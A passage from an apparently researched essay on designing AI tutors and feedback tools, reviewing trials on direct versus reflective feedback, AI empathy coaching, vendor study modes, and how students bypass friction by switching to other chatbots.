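Withholding too much help can leave learners stuck. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), which Fan describes, 329 students received AI feedback consisting of direct advice on what to change, questions that prompted them to reflect, or both. The odds that students would revise their work were about three times as high with direct advice as with reflective questions alone (odds ratio 2.93). Students who got both revised most. Novices often couldn't turn a question such as "Is your explanation clear?" into an improvement, presumably because they didn't know what a clear explanation would look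 like. More revision doesn't necessarily mean more learning, but students are unlikely to learn from feedback they don't use.

It may be better to let learners do the task themselves and have the AI comment on their work. Aakriti Kumar and colleagues tried this in the empathy trial of 968 people, reported in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026). Those with an AI coach received about 120 words of feedback after a practice conversation, then tried again. They got better at the things the coach had commented on, such as acknowledging the other person's feelings and not offering unwanted advice, without talking for longer. The coach's advice was free and immediate, so effortless access to AI isn't always harmful.

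Ahmad (2025), in *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams*, combined both ideas in a large biology course. Students had to explain each answer and say how confident they were, and GPT-4o based its feedback on what they wrote. The evidence that students carried these habits over to their real exams comes only from their own reports.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer versions of this approach to everyone, as ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode. All three favour guiding questions over finished answers. Fan found no public evaluation, up to mid-2026, of whether any such mode improves what students can do alone. She also cites a 2025 comparison by Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou, in which language models instructed to tutor adapted to learners much less well than an established tutoring program. The model that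 followed instructions best tended to give away too much of the answer.

### Opening another chatbot

The main objection to all these designs, which Klein and Klein raise about AI tutors, is that a student can get the answer from another chatbot. In most of these experiments the researchers controlled the only AI available, so the results show how friction affects people who accept it.

Some people get around the added effort even in an experiment. One of Chen and Gero's participants reached the 20-word minimum by adding strings of single letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Maier and colleagues note that some students using older tutoring programs clicked through the hints until the answer appeared, and that those who did tended to learn less.

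Students who switch from a study mode to an ordinary chatbot could remove most of the mode's average benefit. Suppose the mode raises unaided test scores by 10 points among students who stick with it, but 60% switch. The average gain is then 4 points. It would be even smaller if the students who switch are the ones who would have gained most, which seems likely because they are the most eager to skip the work.

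One response is to test people under supervision, which gives them a reason to accept the friction because they can't use another chatbot in the exam. But the Turkish pupils knew they had an exam at the end of the lesson, and many still asked for answers, partly because their practice marks counted too. Schools could stop giving marks for work that a chatbot can do. Frequent short tests would also help, because the pupils who learned less from GPT Base didn't realise it, and they would find out too late from a test in June. Supervised tests don't help most adults, who never take another exam after they leave education.

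Incentives may also help. Pay and feedback together made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong AI answers. A teacher can't put a price on hints, as Wu and colleagues did, if students can get them free elsewhere. Rewarding what people can do without AI still works if they switch chatbots. An employer who wants junior programmers to learn debugging could occasionally have them fix a bug without AI and count the result towards promotion.

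The most ambitious reply is to change how general assistants behave, so that users have no easier chatbot to switch to. Xu and colleagues propose assistants in which several AI agents openly disagree and the user decides between them. They haven't tested this on users, and it would frustrate anyone who only wants a simple fact. A question about fractions often doesn't show whether the person asking is a pupil avoiding homework or a cook halving a recipe. Any company that made answers harder to get for both would also risk losing the cook to a competitor.

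Gentler changes have a better chance of working. The assistant in the experiment by Maier and colleagues started with guidance but gave the full answer to anyone who asked, so users had little reason to leave, and the messages about their own habits still changed what they asked for. To test whether this happens in everyday use, a company or school could make the assistant the default for a randomly chosen half of its students, leave every other chatbot available, and give all the students a supervised test at the end of term. The researchers would have to count students who switched chatbots in their original group, because otherwise they would be measuring how well the design works for students who didn't mind it.
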